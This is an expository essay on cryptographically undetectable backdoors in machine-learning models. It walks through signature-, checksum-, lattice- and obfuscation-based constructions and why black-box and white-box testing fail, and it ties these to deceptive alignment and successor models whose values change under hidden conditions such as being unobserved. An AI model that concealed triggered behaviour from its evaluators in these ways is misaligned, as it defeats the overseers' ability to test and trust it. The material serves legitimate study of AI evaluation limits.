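# Undetectable backdoors and the limits of testing an AI model by its behaviour

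## Backdoors, triggers and testing a model by its answers

A machine-learning model computes a function from inputs to outputs. The input may be a photograph, a loan application or a long written request, and the output a label, a yes or no, or a page of text. Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. A backdoor is a mechanism in the model that changes its behaviour on inputs that meet a hidden condition and leaves its behaviour on other inputs unchanged. The trigger is the input or condition that activates the mechanism. Researchers compare the backdoored model with a clean model, the one they would have had without the mechanism.

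For some years, work on backdoors was mostly experimental. One group would train an image classifier to mislabel any picture containing a certain small patch of pixels, another would find a way to detect such classifiers, and a subtler patch would follow. According to *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), the early definition of a backdoor was informal and guaranteed nothing about whether one could be detected. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced formal definitions and proved that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. What a test can find depends on the tester's access to the model. In a black-box test, the tester chooses inputs and sees only the model's outputs. White-box access gives the tester the model's full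 description, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### A loan classifier with a hidden rule

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a bank that hires an outside company, which they name Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. Each input holds a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and the output is approve or refuse. Before using the classifier, the bank runs it on a set of applications that Snoogle never saw and counts the mistakes. This black-box test works well for its purpose, which is to show whether the classifier does badly on the bank's usual customers.

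Snoogle, however, has built the classifier so that a slight change to any application, for instance to the least significant bits of the requested amount, gets it approved. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service. A customer whom the bank would refuse for 25,000 pays to learn the exact nearby amount that will be approved. Ordinary applicants almost never request such an amount by chance, so the bank's accuracy figure is correct but doesn't help it detect the fraud.

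Vafa (2026) explains in *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT, that accuracy describes a model's average performance and implies nothing about its worst case, so someone can build a model that is accurate overall and wrong on one chosen input. Hilton (2024) similarly argues in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current training methods are good at raising average performance on the kinds of input that training covers but give no good guarantee about the worst input. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its answers.

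So the gap between average and worst case can open when nobody is cheating. AI developers regularly replace a model with a successor, and they would usually like the successor to keep its predecessor's values, meaning the standards that its answers follow when interests conflict: whether it admits an error, say, or helps with a request that would harm a third person. Suppose the evaluators put a large set of inputs to both models and the answers agree on every one. The successor may still depart from its predecessor under a condition that none of those inputs met, such as a date after the release, a request from one particular firm, or a sign in the text that no human will read the result. Call this a gated value change. How much do all those matching answers tell the evaluators about it? (Strictly, the clean model here would be the successor as training would have left it without the gated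 change. The predecessor stands in for it because it is the nearest thing the evaluators have.)

Somebody may have planted such a change, as Snoogle did, or it may have emerged from training without anyone intending it. The emergent case that worries AI safety researchers most is deceptive alignment, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In this hypothetical case, a model has a goal other than the one its training rewards, and it performs well in training because it reasons that this will keep its own goal from being modified. Once it expects no further modification, it pursues its own goal instead. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, treats the deceptively aligned model as a special kind of backdoored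 model. Ordinary training takes the place of Snoogle, and clues that training is over take the place of the odd sum.

### What a million clean answers prove

Suppose the evaluators have no idea what the condition might be and simply draw test inputs at random. Let *p* be the share of inputs on which the successor misbehaves. One random input misses the misbehaviour with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. To see which values of *p* a spotless record makes implausible, set that probability to 5% and solve:

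(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

The approximation uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*N*, at least 95 out of 100 such test runs would have produced a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for new procedures based on a finite series of patients. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3%.

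With *N* = 1 million, the bound is three in a million. A model that answers 100 million requests a day could misbehave 100 times a day and still have a better than one-in-three chance of passing the million-input test without a single failure. Raising the confidence level to 99% takes only modestly more testing, since the bound becomes about 4.6/*N*, but establishing a much lower failure rate takes far more. To rule out misbehaviour on one input in a billion with 95% confidence, the evaluators need three billion clean answers, each judged by a person or a program.

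A worse problem, which no value of *N* fixes, is that the bound applies only to the mixture of inputs the evaluators drew from. If the condition is a date after the release, and every test input carries an earlier date, the failure rate on the test mixture is exactly zero. The test bounds that rate correctly, but it does not limit the failure rate in use. Snoogle can exploit the same weakness by choosing odd sums that the bank would never sample.

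### Conditions that are easy to check and infeasible to meet

Instead of testing random inputs, evaluators can guess at likely trigger conditions, such as dates, company names or signs that nobody is watching, and write tests for each. One good guess can reveal a backdoor that a million random inputs would miss, so this approach makes sense when a person could guess the condition. But cryptography makes it possible to build conditions that nobody can guess, even someone who knows exactly how they work.

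A trigger condition might be that the input contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a particular 600-digit number. If that number came from multiplying two random 300-digit primes, a computer can check any proposed pair in a fraction of a second, but no known method on an ordinary computer will find the pair in a useful amount of time. A tester could read the condition and still be unable to write down a single input that meets it. Better statistics will not remove this obstacle, because it is computational. On the first page of *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, Boneh and Shoup (2016) warn that no amount of unit testing, which checks a program's outputs on chosen inputs, will uncover a security vulnerability in a cryptosystem.

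To define "a useful amount of time" precisely enough for proofs, cryptographers use a number *n*, the security parameter, which one can think of as the length of a secret key in bits. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with *n*, and it may make random choices. For *n* = 256, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs about 17 million, a small number for a computer, while one that tries every key needs 2^*n*, or about 10^77, which is far too many to complete. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues hold only against efficient testers. With unlimited time, a tester could find the trigger by running the model on every possible input.

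A probability is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually stays below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*¹⁰⁰ and the inverse of every other polynomial. For example, 2^−*n* is negligible, but 1/*n*¹⁰ is not. If each attempt has a negligible probability of success, the probability of succeeding at least once in any polynomial number of attempts is also negligible, so repeated attempts don't meaningfully help an efficient tester.

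A one-way function can be computed efficiently but not inverted efficiently. Given only the output for a randomly chosen input, no efficient algorithm can find any input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying large primes is the standard candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Most of the cryptography in daily use would fail without one-way functions, so researchers are comfortable assuming they exist and consider a theorem that needs only this assumption to assume very little.

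With a one-way function one can build a digital signature scheme. The owner runs a program that generates a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check whether a signature belongs to a given message. The scheme is secure if an efficient forger without the secret key has only a negligible probability of producing a valid signature for a message the owner has not signed, even after choosing other messages and seeing the owner's signatures on them. Goldwasser and colleagues use a slightly stronger version, in which the forger also cannot make a second valid signature for a message the owner has already signed.

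Valid pairs of message and signature are thus very rare among all possible strings. Anyone with the public key can recognise one, but only the owner can make one. This makes them nearly perfect triggers, and Goldwasser and colleagues use them to build a backdoor that can be added to any model. The last few digits of a loan amount would be too short for such a trigger, since a patient bank could try them all. In practice the input has to be longer than *n* bits, as a photograph or a page of text easily is.

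### Undetectability as a guessing game

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor replaces the honest training algorithm, Train. It learns from the same source of data and returns a classifier and a secret backdoor key. Activate takes an input and the key and returns a slightly altered input on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. Snoogle runs Backdoor once, and its profile-cleaning service runs Activate for every paying customer.

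Whether the backdoor is undetectable comes down to a game. A referee tosses a coin out of the tester's sight. On heads the referee runs Train; on tails the referee runs Backdoor and withholds the key. A distinguisher, meaning an algorithm that tries to tell a backdoored model from a clean one, examines the model that results and guesses which way the coin fell. Blind guessing wins half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient distinguisher does more than negligibly better. In symbols, write *h* for a model that came from Train, *h̃* for one that came from Backdoor, and *A* for a distinguisher that answers 1 when its verdict is "backdoored". The requirement is that for every efficient *A* the gap

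| Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1] |

is negligible in *n*. A distinguisher with a gap of δ wins the game with probability 1/2 + δ/2, so the symbols and the game express the same condition.

"Every efficient *A*" includes a distinguisher whose programmer has read the source code of Backdoor and knows what kind of trick to look for. Only the key and the coin tosses that produced it stay secret. An undetectable backdoor must also leave accuracy intact, because if Train reliably produced accurate models and Backdoor did not, a distinguisher could win the game by measuring the error rate. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the triggering inputs must have vanishing density in the data, which makes them too rare for the rule of three to rule out at any practical *N*. The guarantee is asymptotic, however. It describes what happens as *n* grows, and by itself it gives no figure for a particular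 network.

The game leaves open what examining a model involves, and the paper distinguishes three levels of access:

- Statistics only. The distinguisher learns averages over the data, such as the error rate, and the backdoor passes if every permitted average differs by at most a tolerance ε between the two kinds of model. The bank would be in this position if an auditor told it the classifier's accuracy and nothing else.
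- Queries only. The distinguisher submits inputs of its own choosing, as many as an efficient algorithm has time for, and sees the outputs. It may pick each input in the light of earlier answers. This is black-box access, and the bank has it if the classifier runs on Snoogle's servers.
- Full weights. The distinguisher receives a complete description of the model, for a neural network every weight and every connection, and may do with it whatever an efficient algorithm can. This is white-box access, which the bank has if Snoogle delivers the network as a file.

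Here, "black-box" and "white-box" describe how much the person looking for the backdoor can see, whereas in much of the earlier literature they described how much the attacker could control. Anyone who holds the weights can also run the model, so a backdoor that cannot be detected by white-box inspection cannot be detected by black-box tests either. But a backdoor that is impossible to set off by trial may still be obvious to anyone who inspects the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, black-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training procedure. Their white-box results cover only particular training algorithms and need more specific assumptions.

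## How a digital signature hides a trigger from every efficient black-box test

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their black-box result by building the backdoor. They take a finished model of any kind and attach a small circuit that checks every input for a secret mark. The circuit replaces the model's answer if the mark is present and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They then have to show that no efficient tester will find an input that carries the mark. They first use a random pattern of bits as the mark, then replace the pattern with a digital signature. The proof for the random pattern needs only elementary probability, and that version already defeats every efficient black-box test.

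### A secret pattern of odd and even counts

Suppose the bank's classifier reads a photographed application form as *d* numbers. Each number records the brightness of one spot relative to mid-grey, so dark spots are negative and light ones positive. Snoogle splits the *d* positions into *n* groups of nearly equal size and tosses a coin for each group to get a secret string *v* of *n* bits. Every input also has a pattern of *n* bits, one per group. A group's bit is 0 if an even number of its values are zero or above, and 1 if an odd number are. The backdoor fires when the input's pattern equals *v*. Engineers call this kind of even-or-odd check a checksum and use it to catch copying errors in data.

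Here is a miniature case with nine numbers in three groups and the secret 0 1 1. The input

(0.4, −0.2, 0.7), (−0.5, 0.1, −0.3), (0.6, 0.05, −0.9)

has two non-negative numbers in the first group, one in the second and two in the third. Its pattern is 0 1 0 and nothing happens. Changing 0.05 to −0.05 leaves one non-negative number in the third group, the pattern becomes 0 1 1, and the backdoor fires. Anyone who knows *v* can do this to any input, since a group with the wrong parity needs only one change of sign. They can also choose the number nearest to zero in each group, which keeps the changes faint.

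Snoogle also controls the substituted answer. It picks one position in advance, and when the backdoor fires, the model outputs the sign of the number there, plus for approve and minus for refuse. Setting that sign may upset the parity of its group, which is why Theorem 5.3 in the paper allows *n* + 1 changes, one for the answer and at most one per group for the pattern. With *n* = 128, that is at most 129 of the three million numbers in a colour photograph of a thousand by a thousand pixels.

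A neural network can do all of this. The simplest artificial neuron, the perceptron, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A perceptron that adds two bits and has a threshold of 2 computes AND. Others compute OR and NOT, and these can be combined into any circuit that works on bits, including those that do the counts, the comparison with *v* and the switch between the two answers. The backdoored model is therefore a neural network like the original, with an extra part running alongside it.

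The rest of Theorem 5.3 concerns inputs that nobody has tampered with. For any given input, each group's parity matches the corresponding bit of *v* with probability 1/2, because a coin toss determined that bit, so all *n* match with probability 2^−*n*. This probability is over Snoogle's coin tosses, whereas the failure rate *p* in the rule of three was a share of the inputs the evaluators happened to sample. The figure 2^−*n* therefore holds for every input, including one that an evaluator has chosen carefully, provided the evaluator doesn't know *v*.

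### What a year of queries can find

A real tester submits many inputs and chooses each one based on the earlier answers. Goldwasser and colleagues give the probability for only one input, but a short argument extends the result to many.

Imagine first that the tester is questioning the clean model. The whole exchange, queries and answers, has nothing to do with *v*, because the clean model does not contain *v*. Now let the same tester question the backdoored model. Until a query matches *v*, every answer is the one the clean model would have given, so the tester goes on to ask exactly the same next question. The two exchanges can part only if one of those *Q* inputs has the pattern *v*. Each does so with probability 2^−*n*, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Hence

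Pr[some answer differs from the clean model's] ≤ *Q* × 2^−*n*.

If the tester makes random choices, the argument holds for every possible outcome of those choices, so it also holds on average. The same quantity bounds the gap in the guessing game, since identical answers give a distinguisher no basis for its guess.

A tester gains nothing by adapting the queries to earlier answers, because each miss rules out only one pattern among 2^*n*. A tester who has 127 of 128 parities right gets the same answer as one who has none right.

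If *n* = 128 and a tester makes a billion queries a second for a year, the tester tries about 3 × 10^16 of the 3.4 × 10^38 possible patterns, so the probability of hitting the trigger is about 10^−22. Reaching even odds at that speed would take about 5 × 10^21 years. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest 2048 as a typical value of *n*, which lowers the one-year probability to about 10^−600.

The bound needs no cryptographic assumption. It holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power, a copy of the clean model and a full account of how Snoogle formed the groups, because the tester sees only answers, and these reveal nothing about *v* beyond the patterns they rule out. The general theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that one-way functions exist, but the checksum doesn't need that assumption for black-box undetectability alone.

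This backdoor is vulnerable to anyone who sees more than the network's answers. The network must contain *v* to compare an input's pattern with it, so anyone who reads the weights can extract *v* and trigger the backdoor at will. Somebody who knows the groups can also get *v* from a single triggered input, since that input's pattern is *v*. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an observer with enough triggered inputs could learn to use the backdoor without reading the network, so Snoogle's first few customers could trigger it themselves.

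### Replacing the pattern with a signature

Digital signatures fix this because the backdoored model needs only the public key. Snoogle keeps the secret signing key, which serves as the backdoor key, outside the model.

Treat the input as a string of bits in three parts: *w*, which is nearly all of it; *y*, a single bit; and *σ*, the last *n* bits. Write *h* for the clean model, with outputs between −1 and 1, and *vk* for the public key. The backdoored model *h̃* is

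*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)^*y* if Verify(*vk*, (*w*, *y*), *σ*) accepts,
*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise.

Verify, the signature scheme's public checking program, accepts if *σ* is a valid signature of the message made up of *w* and *y*. The term (−1)^*y* is +1 when *y* is 0 and −1 when *y* is 1, so *y* determines the answer that a triggered input receives. To trigger the backdoor on a given input, Activate keeps *w*, sets *y* to the desired answer, signs *w* and *y* together with the secret key, and replaces the old *σ* with the new signature. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits.

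If the inputs are lists of numbers, the sign of each number can represent a bit, as in the checksum. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* extends the idea to image classifiers, storing the message and signature in the least significant bits of pixels at fixed positions, where a viewer would not notice them.

### Turning a successful tester into a forger

By Theorem 5.4, if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, this backdoor is black-box undetectable whatever procedure trained the clean model. The proof is a reduction, meaning that it converts an algorithm for one task into an algorithm for another. Suppose that some efficient algorithm *A* can query *h̃* and, with more than negligible probability, finds an input on which *h̃* and *h* disagree. A forger who has been given a public key, and who knows nothing of the secret one, could then do the following:

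1. Train a clean model *h* in the ordinary way.
2. Attach the check to it, which takes only the public key, and so obtain *h̃*.
3. Run *A* and answer its queries with *h̃*.
4. Apply Verify to every input that *A* submits or returns, and stop at the first one that passes.

By the formula, *h* and *h̃* can disagree only where Verify accepts. So whenever *A* succeeds, one of its inputs contains a valid signature, which the forger has obtained without the secret key. Because the signature scheme is secure, this happens only with negligible probability, so no such *A* exists.

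The argument also covers a distinguisher that only guesses whether a model is "backdoored" or "clean", without identifying a suspicious input. It receives the same answers from both models unless one of its queries contains a valid signature, so the probability that it guesses "backdoored" differs between them by at most the probability of forging a signature. A reliable black-box detector for this backdoor could therefore be used to forge signatures. The proof needs to assume only that one-way functions exist, because John Rompel, building on work by Moni Naor and Moti Yung, showed in 1990 that they are enough to construct secure signatures.

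The signature version's guarantee is conditional, whereas with the checksum one can calculate the tester's chances outright. The backdoor is as hard to trigger as the chosen signature scheme is to forge, and for a particular scheme and key length, the evidence that forgery is hard is mostly that capable people have tried and failed. The theorem also covers only finding the trigger, so it does not rule out removing a backdoor without finding it, which is the approach that Vafa teaches.

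### What the weights and the triggered examples give away

With this assumption, Snoogle gets two protections that the checksum lacked. One follows from the same proof. The forger built *h̃*, so it has the complete description and could give *A* all the weights in step 3 without changing the rest of the argument. So even with white-box access, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the two models differ, just as the evaluator could not find the two prime factors of the 600-digit number.

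The other protection, which Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability, is that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares two attackers that both have the backdoored model, including its weights. One can also send inputs it chooses to Activate and receive the triggered versions, as many as an efficient algorithm has time for. Each attacker then tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, but the one with access to Activate may not hand back a triggered input it received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker with access to Activate, there is one without it that does as well, up to a negligible difference.

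The definition is comparative because many classifiers have adversarial examples even without a backdoor. These are inputs that a small change pushes into the wrong class. Anyone may find them, and the signature scheme cannot prevent that.

The proof again relies on signatures being hard to forge. If the attacker with examples produced a new triggered input, that input would contain either a signature on a new message or a new signature on a message that Snoogle had already signed. The proof needs the stronger kind of signature scheme here because it rules out both. Any pair this attacker finds therefore does not depend on the signature check, and an attacker without examples could have found such a pair too. This second attacker generates its own public and secret keys, replaces Snoogle's public key in the model with its own, and runs the first attacker's program, using the secret key to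 supply the triggered examples. The resulting pair exploits a weakness in the clean model, which changing the keys does not affect.

Snoogle can therefore charge every customer separately. Somebody who has bought a triggered application can submit it again, but putting a neighbour's name on it changes *w*, so the signature is no longer valid. This also makes a trigger harder for evaluators to investigate. When a model gives a strange answer, they would normally vary the input a little to see which features cause it. Here, changing even one bit of a triggered input makes the strange answer go away. An evaluator who found such an input in the logs could replay it exactly but could learn almost nothing from testing similar inputs.

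Whether someone else can reuse a trigger depends on what Snoogle signs. In the image attack from *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, the signed message consists of a text the attacker chooses and the picture's correct label. Nothing ties it to the other pixels. Someone who obtained one triggered picture could not sign a new message, but could apparently copy the stamped bits onto a different picture and pass the check. In the 2022 construction, the message is the whole input apart from the signature, which prevents this kind of copying.

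### Three copies and a majority vote

The bank might train the classifier further on its own customers' data and hope that this removes the backdoor.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how bad the network's answers are. At each step, the training program computes the derivative of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Together, these derivatives form the gradient. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, or leaves it unchanged if its derivative is zero.

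None of the bank's training inputs contains a valid signature, since nobody at the bank can make one, so the check returns "no" on all of them. If the last neuron of the check is flat at that value, as a perceptron is, the loss has zero gradient with respect to every weight inside the check. Further training therefore changes the classifier but leaves Snoogle's check intact. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that most natural versions of their signature backdoor persist in this way. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* presents this persistence as an advantage for a model's owner, who can use a signature check as a hidden proof of ownership. Fine-tuning the classifier does not degrade the check, because it sits in a separate circuit. A thief can still get around it by distillation, since a fresh model trained to imitate the old one's answers lacks the check.

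By Theorem 5.7, for any neural network *N* there is a network *N′* that gives the same answer on every input, has one more layer and roughly three times as many neurons, and does not change under gradient descent, regardless of the loss function or the length of training.

The construction places three identical copies of *N* side by side and adds a final neuron that takes a majority vote. This neuron adds the three outputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 3/2. Changing one weight inside a copy, by any amount, can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Since the copies always agree, the sum the final neuron receives is either 0 or 3, so its threshold could be anywhere between those values without affecting the result. Likewise, any one of its three weights could rise from 1 without limit or fall almost to −1/2. A small change to any single weight therefore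 never changes the output on any input. Every derivative of the output is zero, and by the chain rule so is every derivative of a loss computed from the outputs.

These exact zeros are an artefact of the construction, and they are little evidence of how well a backdoor would survive in a network that people actually train. This is partly because the construction uses perceptrons. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent can do almost nothing to train a network of perceptrons, even without the copies. Developers use neurons whose output varies with their input so that training can work.

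Each derivative also measures the effect of changing one weight alone. If the same weight changes in all three copies together, *N′* changes just as *N* would have. The derivatives are zero because the copies agree exactly, and random noise on all the weights at once could break that agreement. Many training programs also add a penalty for large weights to the loss. That penalty depends directly on the weights, not on the outputs, so its derivatives are not zero and the weights would start to move.

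The immunity covers the entire network, including its good behaviour. A bank that tried to fine-tune *N′* would find that the loss did not change at all, which would give it good reason to suspect Snoogle. The more modest observation, that training on unsigned inputs leaves a signature check unchanged, is more worrying. It requires only that the check is flat at "no" and that the training data contains no valid signatures, which is guaranteed as long as the key stays secret.

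### A visible check and a secret key

Anyone who reads the weights and knows what a signature check looks like can easily spot the signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues say that they make no effort to hide it from white-box access. Michael Kim, one of the four, told Quanta Magazine (*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*) that the check could be a separate piece of Python code attached to the network. An evaluator who finds the check can read from its formula what the override does and delete it, without needing to trigger it.

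A more careful Snoogle could make the signature check look more like an ordinary part of the network. Any signature check can be rewritten as many small tests on a few bits each, followed by one large AND, so it can sit beside a network of ordinary depth without adding layers. The paper also gives an example based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie much recent cryptography. In this scheme, a signature is a string of 0s and 1s that solves a set of equations modulo some number *q*, where numbers wrap around after *q* like hours on a clock. The check takes four layers. The first multiplies each bit of the message by each bit of the signature. The second computes the weighted sums in the equations and passes them through a sine wave whose zeros lie exactly at the multiples of *q*. The third tests whether each result is close enough to zero, and the fourth tests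 whether all of them are. Goldwasser and her co-authors think such a network would look more natural than one with an arbitrary checking program inside it, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. They used a different construction to hide a backdoor from someone with white-box access.

The proof also assumes that Verify works on exact bits, while real neural networks compute with real numbers, which computers round to a limited number of digits. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) study how to give a neural network a cryptographic function, such as a secret backdoor, when cryptographers typically design their procedures for digital computers. This mismatch has caused failures. According to the 2025 Real World Crypto talk *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*, an attacker can break in linear time the natural neural-network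 versions of block ciphers, which encrypt data a block at a time under a secret key. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) attack both an unprotected and a protected network version of AES, the most widely used block cipher, and leave open whether the construction as a whole can have a security guarantee at finite precision.

These attacks do not carry over directly, because they steal a secret key stored in the cipher network, and the signature check contains only a public key. But a network version of Verify might have a similar weakness, accepting some input that contains no signature and whose values are neither clearly 0 nor clearly 1. An evaluator with the weights could search for such inputs. Theorem 5.4 would not rule out their success, since it covers only a check that behaves exactly as Verify does. Whether the search would succeed against a carefully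 built check is unknown.

Finally, creating a triggered input requires the signing key. If Snoogle lost the key, the check would remain in the network but would almost certainly never fire again, except on triggered inputs that Snoogle had already handed out. The bank's customers are as unlikely as testers to produce a valid signature by chance, however many honest applications they submit. The backdoor does harm only when the key holder, or someone who got a signed input from the key holder, deliberately submits one.

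## Whether seeing the weights helps

An evaluator who can read the weights can defeat the signature backdoor by finding the signature check and deleting it. Complexity theory gives an early reason to doubt that access to the weights generally removes the limits of black-box testing.

### Comparing two circuits

Suppose the evaluators have the complete wiring of two circuits and want to know whether the circuits agree on every input. If the circuits disagree somewhere, a single input proves it, and anyone can check the proof by running both. If they agree everywhere, nobody knows a comparably short proof that works in all cases. This problem is coNP-complete. It belongs to coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. It is "complete" because an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every question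 in the class, and P would then equal NP.

The core of the proof compares any circuit *C* that has one output bit with a circuit *Z* that always outputs 0. The two agree on every input exactly when no input makes *C* output 1. An efficient test for agreement would therefore also decide whether a circuit can ever output 1. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Networks of perceptrons can compute any circuit, so checking whether two neural networks agree on every input is at least as hard.

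The 600-digit product of two primes is an example. Let *C* output 1 exactly when its input is a factor of that number greater than 1 and smaller than some bound *K*. Anyone can read all of *C*. But anyone who could tell, for each *K*, whether *C* ever outputs 1 could find the smaller prime by binary search on *K* in about a thousand steps.

For someone hunting backdoors, the completeness result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns the hardest pairs of circuits and leaves open how hard a typical pair is. If a successor model were just its predecessor with a signature check attached, comparing the two files would locate the addition in seconds, even though nobody could produce an input on which it changes the output. In practice, evaluators also already know that a model and its successor differ on many inputs. They want to find out whether someone has tampered with the successor.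 To show that the weights do not reveal tampering, cryptographers need backdoored weights that look like clean ones for the models that training typically returns.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues found such a construction for random Fourier features, a learning method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of *m* neurons. Neuron *i* has a list *g_i* of *d* weights, one for each input number, and a shift *b_i* between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the products, a sum written ⟨*g_i*, *x*⟩. Then it adds the shift and takes a cosine:

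φ_*i*(*x*) = cos(2π(⟨*g_i*, *x*⟩ + *b_i*)).

The trainer draws the weights *g_i* from a normal distribution and the shifts from a uniform distribution, and never adjusts either. Training sets only the numbers *w*₁, …, *w_m* that the last neuron uses to combine the cosines. The classifier's answer is the sign of *w*₁φ₁(*x*) + … + *w_m*φ_*m*(*x*).

Snoogle runs this algorithm faithfully on the bank's own data, except that it rigs the draw of the *g_i*. It first picks a secret list of *d* numbers, the backdoor key *s*, and then draws weights for which ⟨*g_i*, *s*⟩ is always extremely close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −12.5. To trigger the backdoor on an input, Activate simply adds *s* to it. The quantity inside each cosine's bracket then moves by a half-integer, which the factor 2π turns into an odd multiple of π, and that reverses the sign of a cosine. If ⟨*g_i*, *x*⟩ + *b_i*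 is 0.1, the neuron outputs cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81. If the key adds 3.5, it outputs cos(7.2π) ≈ −0.81. All the neurons reverse together, so the total reverses whatever values training gave the *w_i*, and a refusal becomes an approval. (The products are only nearly half-integers, so the proof also assumes that no valid input sits almost exactly on the boundary between the two answers.)

The rigged weights lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of the key, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows the direction can see the layers at once, but anyone else has to search a space of *d* dimensions in which the weights otherwise look normal. Earlier researchers exposed backdoors with statistical methods that look for directions of unusual variance, but these methods do not detect the layers.

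Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that a closely related detection problem is at least as hard as the worst cases of two long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. One is to estimate the shortest distance between any two points of the grid, and the other is to find a full set of short steps between points in independent directions. The backdoor relies on the assumption that at least one of these problems has no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. This assumption is more specific than the assumption that one-way functions exist, but much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on it.

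The argument extends from the weights to the whole network. Suppose an efficient detector could tell Snoogle's networks from honest ones. Anyone trying to tell whether a batch of numbers came from a normal or a pancake distribution could use the numbers as the hidden layer, train the last layer in the usual way and run the detector on the result. This would separate the two kinds of numbers, which no efficient method can do if the lattice assumption holds. So by Theorem 6.3 in the paper, the backdoor is undetectable even with white-box access. Having the training data as well, or seeing the random numbers that Snoogle used, doesn't help the bank.

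For any whole number *c*, Snoogle can choose a key that alters only *d*^(1/*c*) of the *d* input numbers, or 100 of a million when *c* = 3. However, the proof relies on the hardness of a lattice problem with only as many dimensions as the key has non-zero entries. A sparser key therefore alters fewer input numbers but gives the detector an easier problem.

This backdoor is also easier to steal than the signature version, because the key is the difference between a triggered input and the original. A customer who compares their application before and after Snoogle's service can apply the same change to anyone else's. An evaluator who recovered one such pair could do the same, and could quickly confirm the backdoor from the weights.

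The bank could prevent the tampering by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that Snoogle used them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take the trainer considerably more work than the training does, and that they suit a client who knows which algorithm to run, which a client who hires Snoogle for its expertise does not. The result also applies only when the hidden layer keeps its initial random weights. Developers normally adjust every layer by gradient descent, and the paper leaves open whether the backdoor could be made to survive that.

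### Hiding a check inside an obfuscated program

The models people use are very different from a single layer of fixed cosines. In a 2024 paper on backdoors in obfuscated networks, Alkis Kalavasis, Amin Karbasi and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a broader class of networks, including language models. Their main tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour.

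At first this seems to be the wrong tool, since a backdoored model differs in behaviour from the clean one by design. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation and judged its guarantee too weak to give white-box undetectability. A standard argument shows how one extra ingredient can bridge the gap. A pseudorandom generator *G* is an efficient function that stretches *n* random bits into 2*n* bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. Now take three programs, padded to the same length and then obfuscated:

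- The clean program is the model as trained.
- The dud program is the model plus a check. The check applies *G* to part of the input and overrides the answer if the result equals a fixed string *r*, which Snoogle chose by tossing 2*n* coins.
- The live program is the same as the dud, except that Snoogle picked a secret *s* and set *r* = *G*(*s*).

The dud's check almost certainly never fires, because *G* has at most 2^*n* outputs among the 2^(2*n*) strings of length 2*n*, so a random *r* is one of them with probability at most 2^−*n*. The clean program and the dud therefore behave identically, and obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The dud and the live program differ only in whether *r* is random or an output of *G*, and telling those apart would break the generator. So no efficient reader can distinguish the clean program from the live one, although the live one has a trigger, *s*.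 The override can be any behaviour Snoogle can program, so such a backdoor could carry a gated value change.

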